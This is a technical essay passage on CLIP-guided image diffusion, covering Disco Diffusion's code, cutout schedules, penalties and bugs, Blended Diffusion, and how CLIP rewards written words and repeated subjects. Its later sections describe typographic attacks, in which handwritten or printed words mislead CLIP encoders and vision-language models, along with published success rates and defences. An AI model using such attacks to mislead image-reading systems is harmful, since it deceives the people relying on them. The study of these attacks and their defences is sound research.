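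The port computes $G$ for several batches of cutouts, and for several CLIP models if the user has chosen more than one, before it backpropagates through the denoiser. It therefore makes that compute-intensive pass only once per step.

### The secondary model

Even one backward pass through the denoiser takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the network's intermediate results until it has computed the gradient. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.disco*, which contains the sampling loop, runs the main denoiser once per step without storing these results. In the plain version, the guidance code then runs the same large network again, stores the intermediate results, and backpropagates through it.

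Crowson trained a smaller, secondary diffusion model to take over this second job. At each step, the small network computes the clean-image estimate that CLIP scores, and the gradient flows back only through that network. The large network still runs once per step to generate the image. The code refers to a tweet by Crowson about the secondary model, and the tweet's ID dates it to 22 November 2021.

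Using the small network adds another approximation. If the two networks estimate different final images from the same noisy one, the gradient improves the small network's estimate, which isn't quite the image the large network is producing. Such small errors matter less than they would in a single long optimization because the program makes a new estimate at every step.

### Clamping the gradient

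CLIP gradients vary a great deal in size, and one very large gradient could wreck a picture. The code therefore measures the gradient's root-mean-square value, a kind of average size over all $N$ colour values, and shrinks the whole gradient if this exceeds 0.05:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i g_i^2},\qquad g\leftarrow g\cdot\frac{\min(r,\,0.05)}{r}$$

If $r$ is 0.4, the code multiplies every number in the gradient by 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, which reduces the gradient's size to the limit of 0.05 without changing its direction. A gradient with an $r$ of 0.02 is already below the limit, so the code leaves it unchanged.

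If a user doubles the guidance scale when $r$ is 0.4 and CLIP supplies the whole gradient, $r$ becomes 0.8. The code then multiplies the gradient by 0.0625, which gives the same result as before. Above the limit, raising the scale only gives CLIP more weight relative to the other penalties that the program adds to the gradient. The limit applies to the picture as a whole, so if the entire gradient fell on 1% of the colour values, each of them could still have a gradient of 0.5.

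How far a clamped gradient moves the picture depends on the noise level. Disco Diffusion uses DDIM, a sampler that can work with far fewer steps, and for DDIM Dhariwal and Nichol put the gradient into the noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x)-\sigma g$$

Substituting this into the formula for the clean-image estimate moves the estimate by

$$\Delta\hat x_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}}\,g$$

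With $g$ at the limit of 0.05, the shift is about 0.093 at $\sigma=0.9$ and 0.0005 at $\sigma=0.1$. The sampler moves only part of the way towards the new estimate in any one step, but a gradient of the same size still shifts the estimate almost 200 times as far early in the run as it does late. CLIP therefore has most of its influence while the large shapes are forming and very little over the last details, where a pixel-level adversarial pattern would be easiest to add.

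### What the denoiser repairs

The CLIP gradient usually contains some changes that improve the picture and some that only exploit CLIP's weaknesses, and the denoiser treats the two differently. Suppose the gradient lightens a patch of 64 by 64 pixels by 0.05 while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9. The change is too small to detect in any single pixel, but averaging over the patch's 4,096 pixels reduces the noise to 0.9/64, or about 0.014, so the lighter patch stands out. The denoiser can then treat it as part of the scene and build on it. A chessboard pattern of the same strength would be just as detectable in principle, but photographs hardly ever contain one, so a network trained on photographs will tend to remove it as noise.

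Avrahami and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They describe all natural images with a given amount of noise added as forming a surface. An edit can move an image off the surface for its noise level, and the next denoising step moves it back towards the surface for the next level. Their argument concerns images pasted together from two sources. The same reasoning should apply to damage from the CLIP gradient, although they didn't test that separately.

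Applying CLIP to the clean-image estimate only partly solves the problem. When Avrahami and colleagues guided their model this way, the CLIP loss often fell without the intended change appearing. They therefore applied random changes of perspective to the estimate. In their examples, the resulting images look more natural than images made from the same starting noise without these changes.

A high guidance scale makes the damage build up faster than the denoiser can remove it. Suppose each nudge adds one unit of damage and each denoising step removes half of what is there. The damage then levels off at two units. Doubling the size of the nudges doubles the damage, which would still be tolerable if the denoiser kept working equally well. But it was trained only on natural pictures with noise added, and its predictions become less reliable as the image departs from them. If it removed only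 a tenth of the damage at each step, the damage would level off at ten times what each nudge adds. No denoising follows the final nudge, so the damage from that nudge stays in the image.

Zbinden (2022), in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, reports that strong guidance pushes colour values outside the range the model was trained on, from −1 to 1, which makes the pictures oversaturated and unnatural. Zbinden was discussing models that take captions as input, but values outside the range are a problem for any denoiser. Disco Diffusion and similar programs include a penalty for them.

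How soon the failure sets in also depends on the model supplying the gradients. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) notes that classifier-guided sampling can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol, however, reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. They had trained their classifier on noisy images, so its gradients were more reliable than those of the public CLIP. Even so, when they guided a diffusion model that took the category as an input, its FID worsened from 4.6 at a scale of 1 to 9.1 at a scale of 10, largely because the images became less varied.

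*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) guided diffusion with a classifier trained to resist adversarial attack, using the same categories and starting noise as Dhariwal and Nichol. Human raters clearly preferred the new pictures, and the FID also improved. This is good evidence that flaws in the guiding model still affect the picture after denoising.

The denoiser also limits which subjects CLIP guidance can produce, though not absolutely. According to Mullis's documentation, results lean heavily towards the subjects in ImageNet, and prompts that name an ImageNet category work very well. Nichol and colleagues removed pictures of people from the training data of GLIDE (filtered), the small public model, and then ran the model in Crowson's program with the public CLIP. The prompt "a happy person" yielded some face-like objects, so CLIP guidance could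 produce a subject they had tried to exclude, but only crudely. Crowson's original program, with its ImageNet model, often gave more recognizable results.

### Blended Diffusion

A user can edit a picture with CLIP-guided diffusion by adding noise to it and starting the run partway through. Mullis recommends skipping 250 to 500 of the 1,000 steps. Skipping more preserves more of the original, but the whole picture can still change.

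Blended Diffusion, which Avrahami and colleagues first posted on 29 November 2021, restricts the change to an area that the user marks. They began by applying the CLIP loss inside the marked area and penalizing changes outside it, but no penalty weight worked well. When they asked for a dog, a weight of 100 let the entire picture change, and a weight of 10,000 prevented the dog from appearing. A weight of 1,000 produced a limited change in the marked area and a background that only resembled the original.

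Their solution was to stop asking the optimizer to preserve the background and to copy it in at every step. The program takes one CLIP-guided step to get a new image $x^{\text{fg}}$. It also adds noise to the original photograph, at a matching level, to get $x^{\text{bg}}$. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside, and the next image is

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{fg}}+(1-m)\odot x^{\text{bg}}$$

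where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The join may be visible at first, but the following denoising step processes both sides together and makes them fit. At the end, the program restores the original pixels outside the mask exactly. Pasting the background in only once, after the run has finished, leaves a visible seam because no denoising follows.

The published pseudocode is inexact. It adds the gradient of the CLIP distance instead of subtracting it, which would move the image away from the text. It also takes the gradient with respect to the clean-image estimate, omitting backpropagation through the denoiser.

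In what they call a preliminary user study, Avrahami and colleagues asked people to rate edits from 1 to 5. They compared their method with the penalty version, with Paint by Word, an earlier GAN-based editor, and with their own adaptation of VQGAN+CLIP to masks:

| Method | Realism | Background kept | Match with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint by Word | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| VQGAN+CLIP with masks | 1.94 | 3.37 | 3.01 |
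| CLIP-guided diffusion with a penalty | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| Blended Diffusion | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.63 |

Both diffusion methods scored far higher for realism than VQGAN+CLIP, as one would expect if repeated denoising keeps a CLIP-guided picture natural. The study covered only six edits, all of GAN-generated pictures, and the researchers had built three of the four programs. The gap in realism is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences may not hold for other pictures.

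The same method can replace a background, turn a rough scribble into an object, or extend a picture beyond its edges. With no prompt, it removes an object and fills the gap. Each result took about 30 seconds on a modern graphics processor, and the program made several and used CLIP to choose among them. Nichol and colleagues followed this procedure when they compared GLIDE with the published examples, picking the best of 64, which would take about 32 minutes at 30 seconds each. CLIP scored only the marked area, so an incomplete object could score well even if it made no sense in the full picture.

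Nichol and colleagues also found in early experiments that copying the background at every step sometimes left visible edges, because the denoiser receives only a noisy version of the surroundings. They retrained GLIDE to take the clean surroundings as an extra input. Its edits had more realistic lighting and shadows, but it sometimes filled the gap with something that suited the scene and didn't match the prompt. When they hid the surroundings and went back to copying, the model followed the prompt more consistently, but the new objects fitted in less smoothly.

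To make the method faster, the same three researchers moved it to diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the picture (Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski, *Blended Latent Diffusion*, 2022). *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) explains that copying the background in compressed form blended poorly at first because the compression loses detail.

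## Disco Diffusion: crops, penalties and settings

Disco Diffusion keeps Crowson's guidance step and adds settings that let users choose which parts of the picture CLIP scores at each stage of a run, how many CLIP models to use, and what penalties to add to the CLIP loss. Many of these settings affect one another, and some don't do what users believed they did.

### Who added what

*Basic disco diffusion with masks* (htoyryla, 2022), published in August, is an adapted copy of version 5.4 that keeps the credits and most of the code. An opening note reads, "Disco is the name of this notebook edit". Crowson had released her notebook under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the code and pass it on.

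Somnai's first version mainly made the notebook easier to use, with saved settings and tidier folders. Somnai added the secondary model in version 2 on 22 November 2021, the day Crowson tweeted about it. Version 3 followed on 24 December with a new cutout method by a programmer called Dango233. It also fixed a bug that had turned pictures black, with testing help from a user called Softology. A contributor called nshepperd supplied the saturation penalty and worked with Dango233 on the quality of short runs. Vark, another contributor, wrote the code that loads several CLIP models at once. Adam Letts, known as gandamu, added 3D animation and later maintained the program.

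In July 2022, Chris Scalf added models from OpenCLIP, an independent project that trains its own versions of CLIP, according to the *Disco Diffusion* change log. The same release included diffusion models for pixel art and watercolour by the artist KaliYuga. Disco Diffusion's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, dates from 24 February 2022, almost four months after version 1. By July 2024, the page had 7,449 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 1,133 copies, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

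### Overview and inner cutouts

Dango233's method uses two kinds of cutout. The first, an overview cutout, contains the whole picture. The code adds black bars to make the picture square, then shrinks it to CLIP's input size. At the default size of 1280 by 768 pixels, the picture shrinks to 224 by about 134, and the bars fill the other 40% of CLIP's input.

An inner cutout is a random square crop, as in the VQGAN notebooks. For a picture of the default size, its side is

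$$\ell = 224+u^{p}\,(768-224)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With the default $p=1$, the average side is 496 pixels, and a crop of that size covers a quarter of the picture. Raising $p$ makes small crops more common. At $p=10$, more than half of them have the minimum side of 224 pixels and cover only 5% of the picture.

The schedule divides every run into 1,000 units, regardless of the number of steps:

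| Part of the run | Overview cutouts | Inner cutouts | Share of the average loss from the whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 units | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Last 600 units | 4 | 12 | 25% |

The older cutout code, which the notebook still uses for image prompts, has no such schedule. It includes the whole frame in three of every 16 cutouts.

Composition comes first because only large shapes survive the heavy noise early in the run. With the notebook's noise schedule, the noise still has a strength of about 0.99 at the switch after 400 units, and the picture underneath has a strength of only 0.16. The clean-image estimate is therefore still a blur. A close-up of it gives CLIP very little to score, while the whole frame may already show a dark mass against a light sky. The noise falls to 0.9 only after about 60% of the run and to 0.5 after about 83%.

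The overview cutouts become less useful late in the run. Shrinking the default picture to CLIP's input size merges about 33 pixels into one, which removes fine texture that CLIP could detect in a small crop.

Starting with mostly inner cutouts would also encourage the repeated subjects that crops tend to cause, because the image has no layout early on to prevent them. Users called this a mosaic effect. This reasoning supports using overview cutouts first, but the change log reports no test of the specific numbers 12 and 4.

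The 12 overview cutouts are also nearly identical, differing only in faint added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a batch has more than four overview cutouts, the code repeats the same frame. It then flips, tilts, shifts and recolours the batch with torchvision, an image library that applies the same random change to every image in it. The older code distorts each cutout separately. The main effect of the 12 copies is to give the whole frame three quarters of the weight in the average.

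Disco Diffusion turns some cutouts grey. A grey cutout contains only light and dark, so a change of hue alone can't improve its score, and its gradient mostly makes pixels lighter or darker. Grey cutouts may help define shapes and edges, especially in the early steps, according to OpenMMLab's notes on its port. The default setting makes 20% of the inner cutouts grey in the first 400 units and none after that.

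A comparison in the code is off by one, so every batch has at least one grey inner cutout, even when the setting is zero. Two of the four overview cutouts in the later phase are also grey. This makes one cutout in 16 grey early in the run and three in 16 later, the opposite of the intended emphasis. Each batch also has a 10% chance of turning entirely grey.

### 46,080 encodings for one picture

At each step the program goes through four batches of 16 cutouts and averages their gradients. Splitting the 64 cutouts into batches saves memory, because the graphics processor handles only 16 at a time, but the scoring takes about four times as long as it would for one batch. A default run has 250 steps and skips the first 10, so each CLIP model encodes

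$$240\times 4\times 16 = 15{,}360$$

images for a single picture.

Three CLIP models are on by default in htoyryla's copy. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are transformers that divide the image into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide, and RN50 is a convolutional network, an older design. The settings file of *floral diffusion*, a program derived from Disco Diffusion, has the same three models, the same cutout schedule and four batches. An old table in the notebook lists a larger convolutional model, RN50x4, in place of RN50, but its heading warns that the defaults there are "heavily outdated". Every model scores its own 64 cutouts, so the total is

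$$15{,}360\times 3 = 46{,}080$$

By comparison, CLIPDraw encodes eight copies in each of 250 rounds, or 2,000 in total. Disco Diffusion could have avoided about a quarter of its encodings by encoding the repeated overview frame once per batch and multiplying its loss by 12, but this would have removed the faint noise that distinguishes the copies.

### Four penalties

The program can add four penalties to the CLIP loss. In the formulas below, $x$ is the blend of the noisy image and the clean-image estimate that CLIP receives, $\hat x_0$ is the clean-image estimate alone, and $N$ is the number of colour values. Each colour value should lie between −1 and 1.

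The total variation penalty is for grain. It adds up the squared differences between each colour value and its neighbours to the right and below:

$$L_{\text{TV}}=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big]$$

This penalty softens sharp edges along with the grain because it squares the differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump of 1 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over ten equal steps adds only $10\times0.1^2=0.1$. An unofficial user guide to the notebook says the penalty smooths flat areas while preserving edges, but that is true of ordinary total variation, which uses absolute differences. *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models* (Lee and Chang, 2022) uses a total variation penalty in a program that builds 3D objects with CLIP. The program leaves the penalty off at the start of each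 run, because it could stop an object from forming at all, and switches it off again towards the end, because it made the objects too smooth.

The range and saturation penalties are both for colour values that go out of bounds. When the program saves the picture, it cuts these values back to the nearest limit, so an area where many values are too high or too low becomes solid white, solid black or a garish flat colour. The two formulas are

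$$L_{\text{range}}=\frac1N\sum_i\max\big(|\hat x_{0,i}|-1,\,0\big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{sat}}=\frac1N\sum_i\max\big(|x_i|-1,\,0\big)$$

A value of 1.2 adds 0.04 to the range penalty's sum and 0.2 to the saturation penalty's. Because the range penalty squares the excess, it pushes weakly on values just outside the limits and strongly on values far outside them. The saturation penalty pushes equally hard on every value outside the limits.

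In both htoyryla's copy and OpenMMLab's port, however, the range penalty has no effect on the picture. The code computes the penalty from the clean-image estimate but takes its gradient with respect to the blend. The blend is computed from the estimate, and the estimate doesn't depend on the blend, so this gradient is zero. The saturation penalty works because the code computes it from the blend.

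The fourth penalty keeps an edited picture close to its starting image. It uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two pictures by their activations in a neural network instead of by their pixels. Here the network is VGG, an older image classifier. If $\phi_l$ stands for the normalized activations at layer $l$, $w_l$ for learned weights and $x^{\text{start}}$ for the starting image, the distance is

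$$L_{\text{start}}=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x^{\text{start}})_{hw}\big)\big\rVert^2$$

where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's output. Moving a blade of grass by a pixel may change many colour values but few of these activations, so the picture can gain new detail while keeping its main shapes.

In OpenMMLab's port, the default weights are 5,000 for CLIP, 150 for range, 1,000 for the starting image, and zero for total variation and saturation. A default run without a starting image therefore has no working penalty, and only the denoiser and the limit on gradient size restrain CLIP. Nichol and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on noisy images, without distortions or perceptual penalties, and their results compared well with those of Crowson's method. This fits their suspicion that the public CLIP made these techniques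 necessary.

### Several CLIP models at once

Vark's code compares the prompt with the picture in several CLIP models and adds up their gradients. The project's credits say that this "may greatly improve accuracy". The argument for it is the same as for averaging over random views. Suppose each model's gradient consists of a part $c$ that all the models share, such as making a cat more visible, and a private part $p_k$ that exploits the weaknesses of model $k$ alone. For three models the sum is

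$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}(c+p_k)=3c+(p_1+p_2+p_3)$$

If the parts unique to each of the three models are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their sum is only $\sqrt3$ times as long as one of them, while the shared part triples in length. So if each unique part is twice as long as the shared part, their sum is only about 1.15 times as long as the summed shared part.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the parts private to each model are unrelated. OpenAI trained its public CLIP models on the same pictures and captions, so they may share weaknesses as well as knowledge. Fort and Whitaker cite earlier work whose adversarial images also fooled commercial models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. A pattern that fools all three CLIP models is part of $c$, so adding their gradients strengthens it as much as it strengthens the cat. Using models with different designs and training data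 should help, but Disco Diffusion's default combination varies only the design.

Lee and Chang tested how much a high CLIP score depends on the model used for guidance. They made 3D objects for 153 prompts using ViT-B/16, then rendered each object from new angles and used CLIP to match the pictures to the prompts. For their best version, ViT-B/16 matched 98.7% of the objects correctly and ViT-B/32 matched 88.2%. For Dream Fields, also guided by ViT-B/16, the figures were 93.5% and 59.8%. ViT-B/32 is a somewhat weaker model, which may explain part of the drop, but not why the drop was about three times as large for Dream Fields. Some of what raised the score in one CLIP model evidently didn't carry over to the other.

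Nobody appears to have measured how combining CLIP models affected Disco Diffusion's output. KaliYuga's *Model Comparison Study for Disco Diffusion v. 5* charts pictures made with different combinations, but leaves out the largest convolutional model because it wouldn't run on a paid Colab account. The charts let users choose a look but contain no scores. Combinations are also hard to compare because the code doesn't divide the summed gradient by the number of models. Adding a model therefore strengthens CLIP relative to the penalties, and a fair comparison would lower the guidance scale as models are added.

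The closest test is again by Lee and Chang, who compared models on 3D objects and judged the results by eye. ViT-L/14, the largest model they tried, produced noisy, incoherent objects when used alone. They suspected that adversarial images are easier to find in a larger model. Pairing it with ViT-B/32 or ViT-B/16 gave finer detail than any single model, in a bonsai plant, for example. A pizza got worse, and they attributed this to the two models scoring different pizza images highly. Two convolutional models, including the RN50 that Disco Diffusion had on by default, gave very noisy results when used alone.

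The only measurements for flat images are of Direct Ascent Synthesis, which combined three versions of ViT-B/32 trained on different data, and those measurements conflict. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason. The choice of models may therefore have mattered more than their number.

### Adjusting the settings

The notebook's instructions linked to the unofficial user guide for current advice. The guide's writer began it in March 2022 and asked several of the programmers for help, but called it an impression of how everything worked and expected it to contain mistakes. The table compares some of the guide's advice with what the code does.

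| Fault | Advice to users | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Blown-out colours: solid white, solid black or extreme saturation | Skip more of the first steps, lower the guidance scale or raise the saturation weight | Early steps allow the largest changes, and the saturation penalty pushes values back into range |
| Mosaic of small fragments | Use fewer inner cutouts, or lower $p$ to make them larger | Gives more weight to the overall composition |
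| Grain | Raise the total variation weight | Smooths the grain but also softens edges |
| Muted colours | Raise the gradient limit from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.3 | Lets CLIP change the picture more at each step |
| Too little contrast | Lower the range weight | Nothing, in the two versions described above |
| Edges too soft | Switch off the random distortions | Removes the flips, tilts and colour changes, but keeps the crops |
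| Starting image lost | Skip about half the steps and raise the starting-image weight | Starts with less noise and penalizes large departures |
| Out of memory | Use fewer cutouts per batch and more batches | Handles fewer images at once, but takes longer |

The advice on blown-out colours makes particular sense. Colour values span a range of only 2, but in the first of 250 steps, a gradient at the default limit shifts the clean-image estimate by about 7.5. A default run skips the first ten steps, so the shift at its first active step is about 5, or about 3 if 25 steps are skipped. The sampler follows each shift only in part, but CLIP can still push colours far out of range in these early steps.

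The contrast advice shows how easily users could mistake chance for an effect. Pictures varied widely between runs, and each could take from five minutes to more than an hour, so few people would have repeated a comparison often enough to notice that a setting did nothing. A better test in the guide was to repeat a run with the gradient limit switched off. If the picture changed drastically, the guidance scale was probably too high.

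The guide also recommended raising the guidance scale for larger pictures, from 5,000 at 512 by 512 pixels to 7,500 at 512 by 768, in proportion to the area. This is roughly right, because CLIP's input stays the same size, so each pixel of a larger picture gets a smaller share of the gradient.

Disco Diffusion divides each prompt weight by the sum of all the weights, so weights of 2 and −1 stay the same, but weights of 1 and −0.9 become 10 and −9. Two nearly opposite weights could therefore make the CLIP gradient very large. The code also doesn't remove the weight from the prompt before passing it to CLIP's text encoder, so for "rocky beach:2" CLIP encodes the colon and the number too.

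No single set of values suited every purpose. A recipe that one user posted for dreamlike pictures combined a guidance scale of at least 18,000 with a total variation weight above 4,000 and a saturation weight above 2,000. *Zero-shot Generation of Coherent Storybook from Plain Text Story using Diffusion Models* (2023), which used CLIP-guided diffusion as a comparison method, reports that the default settings gave "poor image quality". It instead used a guidance scale of 1,600 and a total variation weight of 150, both far lower than in the recipe, and a range weight of 50. Published comparisons with CLIP-guided diffusion therefore depend partly on how much effort researchers put into tuning it.

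### Animation

Disco Diffusion makes an animation by using each finished frame as the starting image for the next. In 2D mode, the program first shifts, rotates or enlarges the old frame. In 3D mode, which Letts first added on 5 February 2022, two other networks estimate how far away each part of the picture is, and the program redraws the scene from a slightly different camera position. In either mode, it then adds noise, skips 60% of the steps by default and runs the rest, while the perceptual penalty keeps the new frame close to the old one. Skipping fewer steps lets CLIP add more detail but makes the film flicker. Small errors can also build up from frame to frame, and Letts had to correct the brightness to stop animations from gradually darkening. At a setting of 250 steps, each new frame runs 100 after skipping. With one batch of cutouts instead of four, as the notebook recommends for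 animation, that takes 4,800 CLIP encodings per frame, or 57,600 for a second of film at 12 frames. Chris Allen's Turbo mode reduced the computation by running diffusion on only one frame in every two to six and filling the gaps with warped, blended copies. A later mode, by Alex Spirin, restyles existing video by estimating how objects move between frames and warping the previous picture to match.

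## What CLIP rewarded: written words, repeated subjects and style keywords

Random views make it harder for the optimizer to raise the CLIP score with patterns that people can't see, but they do much less to prevent visible changes that still match the text after cropping and tilting. The BigGAN dog's score for "A photo of a cat" rose although nobody looking at the picture would see a cat. But if a program receives a prompt about a yeti and writes "Yeti" in a corner, anyone can see why the picture matches the text. The user wanted a drawing of a yeti, but the CLIP score doesn't distinguish a drawing from a label, so making CLIP harder to fool would not remove the word.

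### Words drawn into the picture

Frans and colleagues noticed that CLIPDraw, their pen-stroke program, sometimes drew words from the prompt. For "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appeared in the top right corner. For "Third Eye", versions of both words were scattered across the drawing, and for "Hashtag", the word appeared many times. The prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?" produced a smiling face followed by letters resembling the program's name. They chose these drawings to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how often it happened.

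Cropping and tilting leave most words legible, and when a drawing contains several copies of a word, a random crop will probably include at least one. Mirror-reversing the picture should make most words illegible. The VQGAN+CLIP notebook flipped some of its copies of the image, but CLIPDraw only cropped them and changed their perspective. Letters also take few strokes to draw, and "Yeti" needs fewer than ten of CLIPDraw's 256. Legible writing was probably much harder to produce with BigGAN, which had learned from photographs of objects.

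### One neuron for a thing and its name

OpenAI researchers had published an explanation in March 2021, three months before CLIPDraw. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. Reading helps CLIP with its training task, picking out the right caption for a picture, because many pictures on the internet show a sign, logo or book cover whose words also appear in the caption.

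Goh and colleagues studied individual neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder, mostly in a mid-sized model called RN50x4. One neuron responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". The researchers called such neurons multimodal because they respond to both a thing and its written name. Another neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

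They approximated the score that CLIP gives an image and a text as

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x^{\top}W\,t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $x$ lists the neurons' activations for the image, $t$ is the text vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given prompt, $Wt$ is a list of weights, one for each neuron, so the top of the fraction is a weighted sum of activations. A prompt about Spider-Man gives the Spider-Man neuron a large weight. The score then rises whenever that neuron responds more strongly, whether the cause is a costume or a word, and the gradient favours whichever is easier to draw. Goh and colleagues admit that the approximation is "somewhat extreme", but it captures why a word can stand in for a picture.

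The researchers first tested the weakness by sticking handwritten labels on everyday objects. For a larger test, they used a program to print the same word at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier built on CLIP's activations then chose a category for each picture. The attack counted as a success if adding the word changed the classifier's choice to the category the word suggested.

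| Printed text | Category it suggests | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without any added text, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, partly by looking for neurons that responded to particular text, so an average word would work less well. The article's prose gives the best success rate as 97%, slightly above the highest figure in its table.

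Goh and colleagues call these typographic attacks. Such an attack needs only a pen, and people can see exactly what the attacker has done, whereas making the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle required a program with access to the classifier's gradients. People don't mistake a chihuahua with "pizza" printed over it for a pizza, so a classifier that does is plainly wrong. The case is less clear for a model that matches pictures with captions, because a caption may well describe the writing in a picture.

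OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 along with the study. Two days later, Ryan Murdock tweeted that he was combining that model with VQGAN.

### Written words and newer encoders

CLIP-style encoders still respond to written words, though some much less than OpenAI's originals. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". They collected 1,162 photographs and made a clean copy of each by covering the writing. They then used 99 encoders to label each photograph as either the object or the word. The handwriting lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average.

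| Encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | OpenAI's | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

LAION-2B is a public collection of captioned web images, and SigLIP is a later variant of CLIP with a different loss. The models chose between two labels, the object and the word on the note, so random guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's two models scored below 50%, which means they chose the word more often than the object. One of them, RN50, was on by default in Disco Diffusion. Larger notes caused more errors, but larger encoders were no more resistant than small ones.

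Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of the same design trained on different selections from one pool of web images. The encoder trained on the unfiltered pool correctly labelled 88.7% of the photographs with visible writing. Another, trained only on image-caption pairs to which OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave a high CLIP score, correctly labelled 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passes on ViT-L/14's weakness. A picture containing its own caption would tend to score highly and survive the filter, so the next model would train on more images that teach it to read. The filter may also have improved the model overall, including its reading, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

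Systems that pass an image encoder's output to a language model can partly compensate for the encoder's errors. The LLaVA 1.6 models all use an OpenAI encoder that labelled only 33.9% of the photographs correctly by itself. The version with a 7-billion-parameter language model reached 58.4%, and the one with 34 billion parameters reached 84.9%. Among commercial models, GPT-4o (2024) scored 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored 91.1%.

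Other researchers have traced CLIP's reading of words to particular attention heads in the image encoder. Each layer of a transformer has several of these heads, which control how much information to take from each part of the image. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports that disabling the heads that read words improved accuracy by up to 19.6% on ImageNet photographs with added words. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues searched for such heads in five encoders trained on LAION-2B. The encoders averaged 81.5% on clean photographs and between 45.6% and 57.7% on four collections with misleading words. Blocking image information from reaching the reading heads raised the scores on those collections to between 69.9% and 82.4% and lowered the score on clean photographs by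 one point.

CLIP's ability to read is therefore fairly separate from its ability to recognize objects. One could test the explanation for CLIPDraw's lettering directly by running the program with the reading heads blocked and checking whether the words disappear. The recent experiments measure recognition instead. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), for example, the same group applied a similar change to larger vision-language models and improved the models' answers to questions about pictures with misleading text.

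### Repeated subjects and double meanings

When Frans and colleagues asked CLIPDraw for "a realistic painting of a sailboat", it drew an ocean with many sailboats. Users of the notebooks often saw the same repetition, which may come from the crops. A crop of empty sea matches the prompt poorly, even if there is a good boat elsewhere in the picture.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong this pressure could be. Take a Disco Diffusion picture of the default size, 1280 by 768 pixels, and inner cutouts with the average side of 496 pixels. Suppose each boat is 200 pixels square and sits at mid-height, and that a cutout scores 0.30 if it contains a whole boat and 0.20 otherwise. The two scores are invented, but the shares follow from the geometry:

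| Boats in the picture | Cutouts with a whole boat | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the middle | 38% | 0.238 |
| Two, towards the left and right | 51% | 0.251 |
| Three, evenly spaced | 89% | 0.289 |

Each extra boat raises the average CLIP score across the cutouts, even though the user asked for only one. Cutouts of the whole frame don't encourage extra boats, because a single boat already appears in all of them.

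By the same arithmetic, square pictures should show less repetition. In a 512-pixel VQGAN picture, the average cutout is 368 pixels wide, and every cutout of that size would contain a 200-pixel boat placed in the middle of the picture. Only smaller cutouts would favour a second boat.

The explanation is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. Crowson and colleagues reported fewer repeats when they shifted and tilted the copies, but that doesn't show what caused the repeats. CLIPDraw also used random crops, so its sailboats are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. A better test would generate pictures from the same noise with and without crops, then count the subjects in each.

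CLIP itself may also contribute. At the end of RN50x4's image encoder, an attention step combines the activations $x_i$ from all positions in the image into a single vector:

$$y=W_oW_v\sum_i A_i\,x_i$$

The weights $A_i$ add up to 1, and $W_o$ and $W_v$ are fixed matrices. If all the weights were equal, a neuron that responded to sailboats at four positions would contribute four times as much as one that responded at a single position. This favours pictures in which boats cover more of the area, whether there is one large boat or several small ones. In practice the weights differ and can be concentrated on one boat, which shrinks the advantage. Goh and colleagues found neurons that distinguish pictures by how many copies of a thing they contain, so information about number reaches the end of the encoder. However, "a sailboat" is also a reasonable caption for many photographs with other boats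 in the background.

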